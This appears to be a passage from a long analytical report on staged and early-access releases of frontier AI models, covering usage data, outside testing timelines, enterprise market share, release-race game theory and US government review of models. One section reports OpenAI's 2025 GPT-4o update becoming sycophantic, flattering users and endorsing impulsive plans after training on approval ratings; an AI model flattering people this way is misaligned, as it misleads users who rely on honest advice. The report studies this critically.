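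Some of what Anthropic learned in the pilot did apply later. It keeps a library of successful attacks, drawn partly from monitoring real use, and trains later models to resist them. Anthropic doesn't say in its posts about the product how many of these attacks came from the pilot, so the improvement may be due more to professional testers and better models.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

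In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. This behavior was common enough to appear in even a small trial, unlike a one-in-a-million fault.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which some users got the new version, others kept the old one, and the company compared how the two groups rated and used them. The small group with the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them.

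OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A larger A/B test would not have helped. People enjoy flattery, at least at first, so more users would only have given more approving ratings. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, which it believes contributed to the fault. The test therefore judged the update partly by the same kind of signal used to train it.

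OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. It also proposed an extra "alpha" phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. Volunteers are unrepresentative, but they can explain what bothers them, and thumbs-up ratings don't record that.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not given enough attention to people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been less common a year earlier. Even years of experience with a product can become outdated as its users change.

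### Business and consumer use

Many early-access programmes consist mostly of businesses, whose use may differ from the public's. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, compares use of the company's consumer website, Claude.ai, with its API traffic, which comes mainly from businesses and developers.

In September 2025 Anthropic classified 77% of business uses of the API as automation, in which Claude does a task with little further human input. The share on Claude.ai was about 50%. The gap has probably narrowed since then, because automation fell sharply in the API data for February 2026.

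Business use is also concentrated on fewer tasks, and the two groups have been diverging. The table combines figures that Anthropic published in January and March 2026.

| Share of use taken by the ten most common tasks | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Claude.ai | 23% | 24% | 19% |

Consumer use was spreading across more tasks, partly because many new users were casual users who asked about sports results or home repairs. The personal share of Claude.ai conversations rose from 35% to 42% between November and February, in part because student holidays reduced coursework.

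OpenAI's figures show a similar contrast. A study of ChatGPT found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. OpenAI (2026) reports that the balance between work and non-work use on consumer accounts was still following past trends in early 2026. But among business customers, the coding and work agent Codex produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026.

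These percentages aren't directly comparable because the consumer figure counts messages and the business figure counts tokens. A long agent task produces far more tokens than a quick question. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also leaves out business accounts and Codex, so it probably understates technical work.

The interface also affects how people use a model. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session took a single instruction. People left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code even when the same class of model was answering. A chat preview, where a person reads each reply, may therefore miss faults that appear when an agent works alone.

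A developer also cannot treat businesses as one group. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026) reports that in January, the heaviest-using tenth of its business customers generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as those in the middle. By June, they generated 8.3 times as many. Between February and the summer, the number of weekly Codex users grew 108-fold in legal departments and 5-fold in engineering. Legal use probably started from a very small base, but a developer would still have learned much more about engineers than about lawyers from a preview in February.

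A business preview is a reasonable guide to how a model handles code and repetitive office work. It provides little evidence of how the model answers a lonely teenager or a patient with a worrying test result, because few businesses will ask it similar questions.

### Following the same people over time

When later use differs from early use, either the early users have changed their behavior or different people have joined. Telling these explanations apart requires tracking the same users over time.

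OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) tracked a sample of new accounts. After six months, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second result is weaker evidence of growing use, because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, a total that can't fall. But the rise in messages suggests that use during a short preview underestimates how much people will eventually use a model.

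Anthropic compared newer and longer-term users at a single point in time. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work, and their conversations succeeded about 5 points more often, as judged by Claude. The gap in success was still about 4 points between users with similar tasks, models and countries. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, but they may also have been more skilled from the start. Anthropic noted that its data excluded people who had a bad experience and left.

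Developers' employees are the earliest users. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same staff over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) uses OpenAI's staff to suggest how people may use AI once the obstacles to adoption are gone, because these employees have no usage limits and share a lot of advice.

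Staff use is probably a better guide to what is possible than to what is typical, because staff work alongside the people who built the model and customers do not. In OpenAI's data, 95% of its active staff used plugins (add-ons that connect an agent to company data and tools) each week, compared with 21% at the heaviest-using customers and 9% at typical ones.

None of these studies follows the same outside users from a limited preview into general availability, which would most directly test what early use predicts. Anthropic is well placed to run such a study because Glasswing's partners started with Mythos Preview. It could compare their later use of its models with that of customers who joined after the public release of Fable 5.

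### How long outside testers get

Expert testers can make up for a small sample by deliberately looking for the worst behaviour, but they often get very little time to do it. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with help from Claude and spot-checked. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

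| Model | Release | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

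The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. Of the listed models, only GPT-5 came close, since METR received a first version four weeks before release. The list may be unrepresentative because developers often don't publish how long testers had.

Short access limited evaluation most clearly with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received a version less than two weeks before release and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

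What testers can see matters as much as how long they have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access to the model:

- **Black-box:** testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning.
- **Grey-box:** they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token.
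- **White-box:** they can examine all of the internal workings and fine-tune the model.

When the public version of a model refuses a request, a tester with only black-box access can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or its safeguards are hiding it. Testers can find out by using a version without refusals, and fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss. More time lets testers design experiments for the particular model, fix their own mistakes and rerun tests with odd results.

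Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in ability, and white-box access for the largest jumps. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra would probably belong in the last group. Deeper access makes leaks of trade secrets or safeguard details more likely, but developers can limit that risk with temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised access.

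A developer can also invite testers to look for risks that it hasn't thought of. In December 2024 OpenAI asked safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models so that they could build new tests or demonstrate dangerous abilities under controlled conditions. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* describes this as a supplement to its formal testing. It should be treated that way, because volunteers choose to test what interests them and may all leave the same risks untested.

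### Which patterns carry over

Early use most reliably predicts later use when it shows that a model can do something. Once Glasswing's partners had used Mythos Preview to find serious flaws, no larger sample was needed to establish that it could. Early use is much less reliable evidence that a problem won't appear later, especially if the problem is rare or depends on an attacker's skill.

Among ordinary users, the direction of a change is easier to predict than its size. Copilot will probably keep saving people time on email, but a developer can't tell from a few firms how many workers will use it, or from any number of isolated users how an office will reorganise. The mix of tasks in early use predicts the later mix least well when a release moves from businesses to consumers.

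Developers can reduce these errors by adding a middle stage with a broader group of users. Extending the preview from 500,000 sessions to five million would raise the chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million sessions from 39% to 99%, provided the new users resembled the public and someone was looking for that fault.

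## Does early access win enterprise customers?

Payment records from tens of thousands of American businesses do not show Anthropic gaining customers faster after it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, or OpenAI doing so after its own previews. Faster growth would be expected if early access won customers before rivals could offer anything similar. Anthropic grew fastest in the two months before April, and coding tools, prices and the quality of generally available models fit the later changes better than early access does.

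### Who leads the business market

Analysts measure market share by counting the firms that pay a supplier, adding up what those firms pay, or comparing suppliers' total revenue. The results can differ widely. If nine firms each pay one AI company $100 a month and a tenth firm pays a rival AI company $10,000 a month, the first company has 90% of the customers but only about 8% of the spending.

Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for businesses, publishes the most detailed figures. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by its lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. That 1% accounts for about 80% of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's lead is therefore much larger in spending than in customers, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3*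 (2026).

Ramp's customers lean towards startups and technology firms. Among large companies, OpenAI was still ahead in a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* and in a survey of about 500 respondents cited in SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now* (2026). But Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic first. Its survey covered 495 American decision-makers, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

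| Measure | Leader | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Firms on Ramp paying each company, October 2026 | Anthropic | 44.8%, compared with 40.6% for OpenAI |
| Token spending on Ramp, late October 2026 | Anthropic | 60.5% of the total |
| Companies using each model and planning to continue, March 2026 | OpenAI | 56%, compared with 48% for Claude and 40% for Google's Gemini |
| Spending on models, a16z survey, late 2025 | OpenAI | About 56% of the total |
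| Spending on models, Menlo Ventures survey, November 2025 | Anthropic | 40% of the total |
| Annualised revenue, summer 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion, compared with over $40 billion for OpenAI |

The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic and a16z invests in OpenAI. Each investor's survey put the company it backs first. The choice of respondents may explain this even if the questions were unbiased, since a16z polled only 100 executives, all at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Both surveys are also about a year old, and this market changes quickly.

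The revenue figures, which Willison took from a Financial Times report, include sales to consumers as well as businesses. Business customers provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). OpenAI's total includes very large consumer sales, so Anthropic's lead in business sales is probably bigger than the totals suggest.

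Anthropic has since reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, slightly above the earlier estimate and about twelve times that of a year before (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). More than 1,900 customers had each spent at least $1 million over twelve months. According to Sacra, the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Winning or losing one of them would therefore greatly affect Anthropic's revenue while hardly changing the share of firms that are its customers.

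Google's position is harder to judge. Only 4.5% of firms on Ramp paid it for AI in the spring, but Ramp (2026) thinks this is an undercount because many businesses get Gemini with Google's office software. Microsoft leads in AI applications, partly because it built Copilot into programs that companies already use. According to Menlo Ventures, applications took more than half of business spending on AI in 2025, so figures for models alone leave out much of the market.

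Microsoft and Amazon also earn money from other companies' models. Both sell Claude, and Amazon also sells GPT-6 Astra. Sacra's *OpenAI Losing Enterprise Market Share* credits Amazon's cloud with part of Anthropic's success in coding. A business that already buys through a cloud company may be able to use a new model without signing a new contract, which makes an early, direct relationship with the developer less valuable.

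### What changed after each launch

The table lists the main launches and price cuts of 2026 alongside the change in the share of firms on Ramp that paid each company. The January figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). The February and March figures are calculated from the January and April reports.

| Month in 2026 | Main events | Anthropic, percentage points | OpenAI, percentage points |
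|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic launches Cowork, an agent for office work | +2.8 | −0.9 |
| February and March | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | +11.1 | −0.7 |
| April | Mythos Preview for selected organisations; OpenAI widens Trusted Access a week later | +3.8 | −2.9 |
| May | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders | +2.5 | −0.1 |
| June | Fable 5 goes on general sale, then Anthropic suspends it; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
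| July | Fable 5 returns; GPT-5.6 goes on general sale; OpenAI cuts prices | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| August | OpenAI introduces Daybreak Blue and Red | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| September | Fable 5.1; GPT-6 Astra | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| October | Anthropic opens Mythos to applicants and cuts prices | +1.1 | 0 |

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) introduced a new method with the May figures, so changes before and after May are only roughly comparable in size. Ramp also revises earlier months as more payments arrive.

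Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, the month it announced Mythos Preview. The pattern of Anthropic's gains gives little reason to credit the restricted release. In February and March, when Anthropic wasn't restricting access to any model, it gained about three times as much as in April, and after April its monthly gains shrank until October.

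Early access could have directly added less than 0.1 percentage points to these figures, even if all of Glasswing's first 50 or so members had been on Ramp and new to Anthropic, because the sample covers 70,000 firms. Any larger effect had to come from the publicity. The publicity may have kept April's gain from being smaller, but there is no sign that it sped up Anthropic's growth. Claude also had frequent outages and usage limits that spring, so the later slowdown doesn't show that restricting Mythos put customers off.

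Revenue followed much the same timetable. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hits $30 Billion Run Rate as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*. The number of customers spending over $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to more than 1,000 in early April. Nearly all of this growth came before the public had heard of Project Glasswing, though some partners were already testing the model.

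OpenAI's revenue growth seems better explained by general releases than by previews. The Financial Times reported that the company's annualised revenue had grown 35% since the start of the quarter, and linked the growth to the general release of GPT-5.6 in July. The share of firms in Ramp's sample that pay OpenAI rose only 0.2 percentage points that month, so most of the added revenue must have come from existing business customers, consumers, or firms outside the sample.

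OpenAI's best month on Ramp in 2026 was September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. It gained a similar 1.5 points in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, according to Ramp's *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch* (2025). Customers apparently respond to a major new model that they can buy. Astra's early access lasted only five days, which was too short to separate its effect from that of the general launch.

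In November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a select group and released GPT-6.2 Astra more widely. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Ramp customers' spending on OpenAI nevertheless fell 6.2% that month, while their spending on Anthropic rose 5.5%. One month of data is weak evidence, especially when the month includes a national holiday, but a seller would hope for spending to rise after a restricted launch, not fall.

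### Price, quality and coding tools

Fable 5 had the commercial advantages that a limited release is supposed to create. For two months, Anthropic had described this class of model as too dangerous to sell, and then the government briefly blocked it. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* called Fable 5 the best model ever to reach the market and tracked what businesses bought a month later.

| Share of each developer's business sales on Ramp | Tokens | Spending |
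|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, among Anthropic's models | 6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, among OpenAI's models | 25% | 23% |

Ramp blamed the price, which was twice Sol's, and concluded that Fable 5 had reached the limit of what businesses would pay for better performance. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the suspension, the classifiers and the data retention rule may also have put buyers off. All three were part of a cautious release, so Anthropic may have lost some sales by being cautious, but their effects can't be separated from that of the price using Ramp's figures.

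Price clearly mattered elsewhere. By September the average price businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41% from its March peak, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Some firms had made cheaper models the default for all their staff. *AI交易裂缝扩大* (许) reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two smaller GPT-5.6 models by up to 80% in late July, within three days of China's Moonshot publishing the weights of its Kimi K3 model. In October Anthropic cut one of its prices by 90% to match that of one of those OpenAI models (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*).

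OpenAI's share rose by just 0.1 points in August, so its July price cuts did not bring in many new firms. Businesses may respond to a cheaper model by shifting work between suppliers they already pay, which would not change the number of customers each supplier has. Businesses also care about more than price. Kharazian found that frontier models' share of a firm's AI spending rose from 25% soon after it started using AI in earnest to 64% by its twenty-first month.

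Anthropic's rise is most closely linked to coding tools. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Anthropic (2026) reported that business subscriptions to Claude Code had quadrupled between the start of the year and February, two months before it announced Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's share-sale filing, employers paid under $75 a month on average for a business user who did not use Claude Code, and roughly 20 times as much for one in the top 5% of those who did.

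Even this is a correlation. Engineers who want to use a lot of AI are more likely to take up Claude Code, so the tool may not have caused all of the extra spending. But the timing is consistent with Claude Code increasing spending, and the same can't be said of early access.

### Most buyers use several suppliers

In January, 16% of firms on Ramp paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, double the share a year earlier. Kharazian suggested that different teams might prefer different models, in which case the overlap would last, or that companies might be trying out a second supplier before settling on one, in which case it would shrink.

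The overlap between the two companies' customers has almost certainly grown since January. In October their shares of firms added up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of firms paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is half of the firms that bought AI and nearly two thirds of Anthropic's customers. Part of the increase may come from the change of method, but there is no sign that companies are settling on a single supplier.

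The heaviest users spread their spending across more providers. Among firms using platforms that offer hundreds of models, including open ones, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 85.8% also paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). These firms were adding cheaper models while keeping the expensive ones. A new entrant can also benefit from firms' willingness to pay several providers. Between September and October, the share of firms paying SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, rose from about 4% to 6.3%.

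Ramp called the cost of switching between Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex "minimal". In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the recycling company Mill, called the danger of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential" for AI companies. If customers can switch this easily, an AI company is unlikely to keep a lead that depends on having a model two months early.

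However, Anthropic's customers tend to stay and spend more. Its filing reports net revenue retention of about 900%. On the usual definition, this means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September, after accounting for those who left. Most of the company's growth therefore probably came from customers it had won long before Mythos existed. Early access might have helped expand some of those accounts, but outsiders would need customer-level data to find out.

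A cautious release might still attract buyers by giving the developer a reputation for care. In a 2024 Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024), 46% of organisations gave security and safety as a reason for changing models, slightly more than the share that named price (44%) or performance (42%). However, Fable 5's slow start suggests that many buyers say they want safety and then choose on price, or that by "security" they mean protecting their own data.

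### Why a company might release early anyway

Developers may find early release hard to resist even if it wins fewer customers than they hope. In a simple game that illustrates this, two companies each have a new model and must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to wait for better safeguards or ship early. The numbers below are invented and show company A's profit. The game is the same for company B.

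| Company A's choice | B waits | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 2 |
| Ship early | 7 | 3 |

If B waits, A gets 7 by shipping and 5 by waiting. If B ships, A gets 3 by shipping and 2 by waiting. Shipping is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both ship and get 3 each, although both would have preferred the outcome where they both wait and get 5 each.

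Now suppose that shipping early carries an expected loss of 3, for example from a 30% chance of an accident or a government ban that would reduce the company's payoff by 10. A's payoff from shipping falls to 4 if B waits and to 0 if B ships. Waiting is then better in both cases, with payoffs of 5 and 2.

In this example, shipping is the better choice whatever the other company does if the expected loss from shipping is below 1, and waiting is better if that loss is above 2. Between those values, each company wants to ship only if the other waits. Each company considers only its own loss, which may be much smaller than the total. If outsiders bore four fifths of the harm in the 30% case, the company's expected loss would be 0.6 and it would ship.

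The market data are also relevant to the first table. When most customers pay both companies and can move work between them quickly, going first should earn less than 7, and the loss from going second should be smaller than the table implies. If the figures were 6 and 4, for instance, A would do better to wait whenever B shipped, even with no risk of an accident. Developers may therefore be racing for a smaller advantage than they expect.

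Real companies also play this game repeatedly, so each could wait as long as the other does and ship if the other ships first. That is harder to sustain with more competitors, and SpaceXAI's growth and the Chinese developers' open models have added several. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow its most advanced work only together with the rest of the industry, which is what a company would say if it thought it was in this game.

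### Selling only to vetted businesses

A limited preview adds a third choice. The developer earns some money and attention from a small group of vetted customers, at lower risk than a full release. The next table gives A's payoffs after subtracting an expected loss of 3 for a full release and 0.5 for a limited preview.

| Company A's choice | B waits | B sells to vetted businesses | B ships to everyone |
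|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Sell to vetted businesses | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Ship to everyone | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Vetted sales are now the best choice in every column, so both companies hold previews and get 4.5 each. That is much better than the 0 they would get if both shipped to everyone, but slightly worse than the 5 if both waited. The preview therefore reduces the danger of the race without ending it. If the preview's expected loss rose above 1, waiting would be best again. Stolen accounts or weak vetting could raise the loss that far.

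OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have copied one another's early-access releases in 2026. OpenAI widened Trusted Access soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by early October Google had launched Gemini 4 Argon for cyber defence before offering it to other customers, according to Rike and Buchanan. But OpenAI had started its programme in February, and all three companies had similar safety reasons to begin with defenders, so the order of events doesn't prove copying.

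The third choice is troubling mainly because it could cover so much of the market. Since 1% of firms provide about 80% of the two leading companies' business revenue, a developer could in principle sell a model only to the biggest spenders and give up about a fifth of that revenue. It would then have little commercial reason ever to serve everyone else. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members for the importance of their software rather than their spending, but a later programme with looser criteria could become a list of the biggest spenders.

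### What buyers lose

A business that uses models for ordinary office work and coding probably loses little if it has to wait a few months for a new one. Most firms bought hardly any Fable 5 even when they could. Waiting hurts a company more when its rivals get a model that improves the product they sell, such as security testing.

An interruption is worse for customers than a delay because they have already changed their work to suit the model. Fable 5 was available for three of its first 22 days. A company that rebuilt a process around it in those three days had to move the work to another model, test the results again, and decide whether to move it back. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned launch, which was easier on customers because none of them depended on it yet.

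Companies also have to plan for changes in the terms. After Anthropic dropped its data retention rule, for example, a bank that had ruled out Fable 5 in June had to repeat its review in the autumn. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* warns that prices are still partly subsidised and that investors will want the subsidies to end. It adds that new usage limits had already frustrated many customers.

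So far prices have fallen, but bills have been hard to predict because agents use so many tokens. Uber's technology chief said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget by spring. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

A second supplier protects a business against most of these problems, but the business has to test both models on its own tasks, check two sets of terms, and avoid features that only one developer offers. The protection is weaker for the most restricted work. A security team approved for Mythos cannot switch to GPT-6 Cyber unless OpenAI has also approved the team, so it needs to apply to both programmes before either becomes unavailable.

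## Who should decide who gets access first?

In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview, and no law governed how it chose them. By the end of June, the US government had objected to a list of additional users, put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

Developers can continue to decide who gets access first, or the government can choose or approve the recipients. As a compromise, developers could choose under public rules that set out what they must test and who can overrule them. During 2026, the United States moved some way towards government choice through a process it called voluntary.

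### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to attend. The law firm DWT reports that Trump had worried about stifling innovation, and that the only substantive change was to cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30.

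The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials. The order contains no public test for which models qualify, such as an amount of computing power or a list of abilities. The agencies set the threshold as part of the classified process.

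They also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
- work with the government to select those partners.

The government's 30-day review comes before the partners get access, so it can use up part of the defenders' head start. With Mythos Preview, that head start lasted at most 152 days. A full 30-day review would have taken about a fifth of that time, and the 90-day review in the draft almost three fifths, unless the developer was still doing its own tests during the review.

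The order names two purposes for choosing trusted partners, secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure, but sets no criteria for choosing them. A separate section directs CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The developers' own programmes were slow to reach these kinds of organisations.

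The same section creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, check them and prioritise patches. Fixing flaws has held defenders back more than finding them has, so an effective clearinghouse could protect more people than a better list of early-access partners.

The framework section ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer covers only that section, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. So ten days later, the Commerce Department could use export law to require approval for foreign users of Fable 5 without contradicting the order. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company that officials reject as a trusted partner can't sue them under it.

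The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. DWT traced this testing to the Biden administration and expected CAISI's experts to play a meaningful part in the new reviews. But the order's benchmark covers only hacking, so it would not have measured the problems that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

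### The GPT-5.6 preview

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early test of government involvement, before the framework existed. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' abilities before the launch on 26 June. At their request, it began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether officials could reject a partner. That power would have made the process much closer to licensing.

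The security case was reasonable for Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. It was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with about a third as many output tokens. But it did not produce a complete working exploit on its own in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, though it found bugs and some building blocks for an attack. OpenAI considered it better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks.

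The preview restricted Terra and Luna along with Sol, but the case for restricting them was much weaker. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public, and Luna was a cheaper model for everyday use.

OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. It still agreed to a short preview because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release and it was helping the administration design a repeatable process. GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

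Thirteen days is a modest delay, and OpenAI planned to use the preview to find out whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work. But OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence that the process was voluntary. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

### A voluntary process with hidden rules

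Hess (2026) reports in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in late July developers were still unsure how the review would work and what counted as a frontier model. It was also unclear whether they could really decline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

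The White House would not disclose what its AI framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September, and it remained unpublished in mid-October.

By then critics were calling the process licensing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system that left basic matters unclear, including which models it covered and whether participating developers could still share models with foreign governments. If developers couldn't, Britain's AI Security Institute might lose access to the models it tests.

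Refusing a voluntary process can also hurt a developer. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a guide from the law firm Skadden, that the order has no penalties for staying out. But they warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting federal security help. DWT raised the possibility that officials would use the review period to extract concessions, and pointed out that a classified threshold lets officials widen or narrow their reach without telling the public.

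GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out about a month after the framework was final, followed by Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't check whether the framework should have covered each model or whether officials held the three companies to the same standard. The government's role is easier to see in Anthropic's verification programme, where officials and the company jointly review every new application for the least restricted tier.

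The government has serious reasons for wanting a role. Its intelligence agencies know things about foreign attackers that a developer doesn't, and one company's mistake can endanger systems that everyone uses. The danger was already real by June. According to DWT, Google had just reported the first attacker it knew of to exploit an unpublished flaw with an AI-developed technique.

There are also good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and an enemy could learn which attacks worry the government most. But neither is a reason to hide the rules about who decides, how long a review may take and how a company can challenge the result. A government can also release some results without explaining how to carry out an attack, as Britain's institute did when it published how named models performed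 on its cyber ranges.

### What the EU and Britain require

The European Union's AI Act places binding obligations on developers of general-purpose models, with significant penalties for breaking them, as Levi and colleagues explain. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, but they do not need a regulator's permission to launch. The EU's code of practice adds detail, such as how long testing should take.

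Britain has no equivalent requirement. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release by agreement with developers. Levi and colleagues still consider this a more established government role than the American one. In both places, data protection authorities may expect a developer to consult them first if its assessment finds that a high risk to individuals remains.

These rules mostly cover whether a developer has checked its model. They let the developer decide which customers get it first, so they do little for a European hospital that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away.

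### Amodei's proposal

Within days of the executive order's signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for more than it provided. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development.

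*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), a long reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the details. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model each time they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would then test it. The government could block training, internal use or release, but only through a defined process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had its own reasons to want that protection, because it had been subject to a hurried government decision in June.

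Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the period substantially. The wait would not delay customers' access, because the developer could sell the model in the meantime. It would add a stage to internal deployment but would not prevent accidents during training or testing.

Lifland's group supported the waiting period but wanted a longer one. Its forecasting model suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. The group estimates that, if the company kept this up, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of white-collar work by about four. These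 estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

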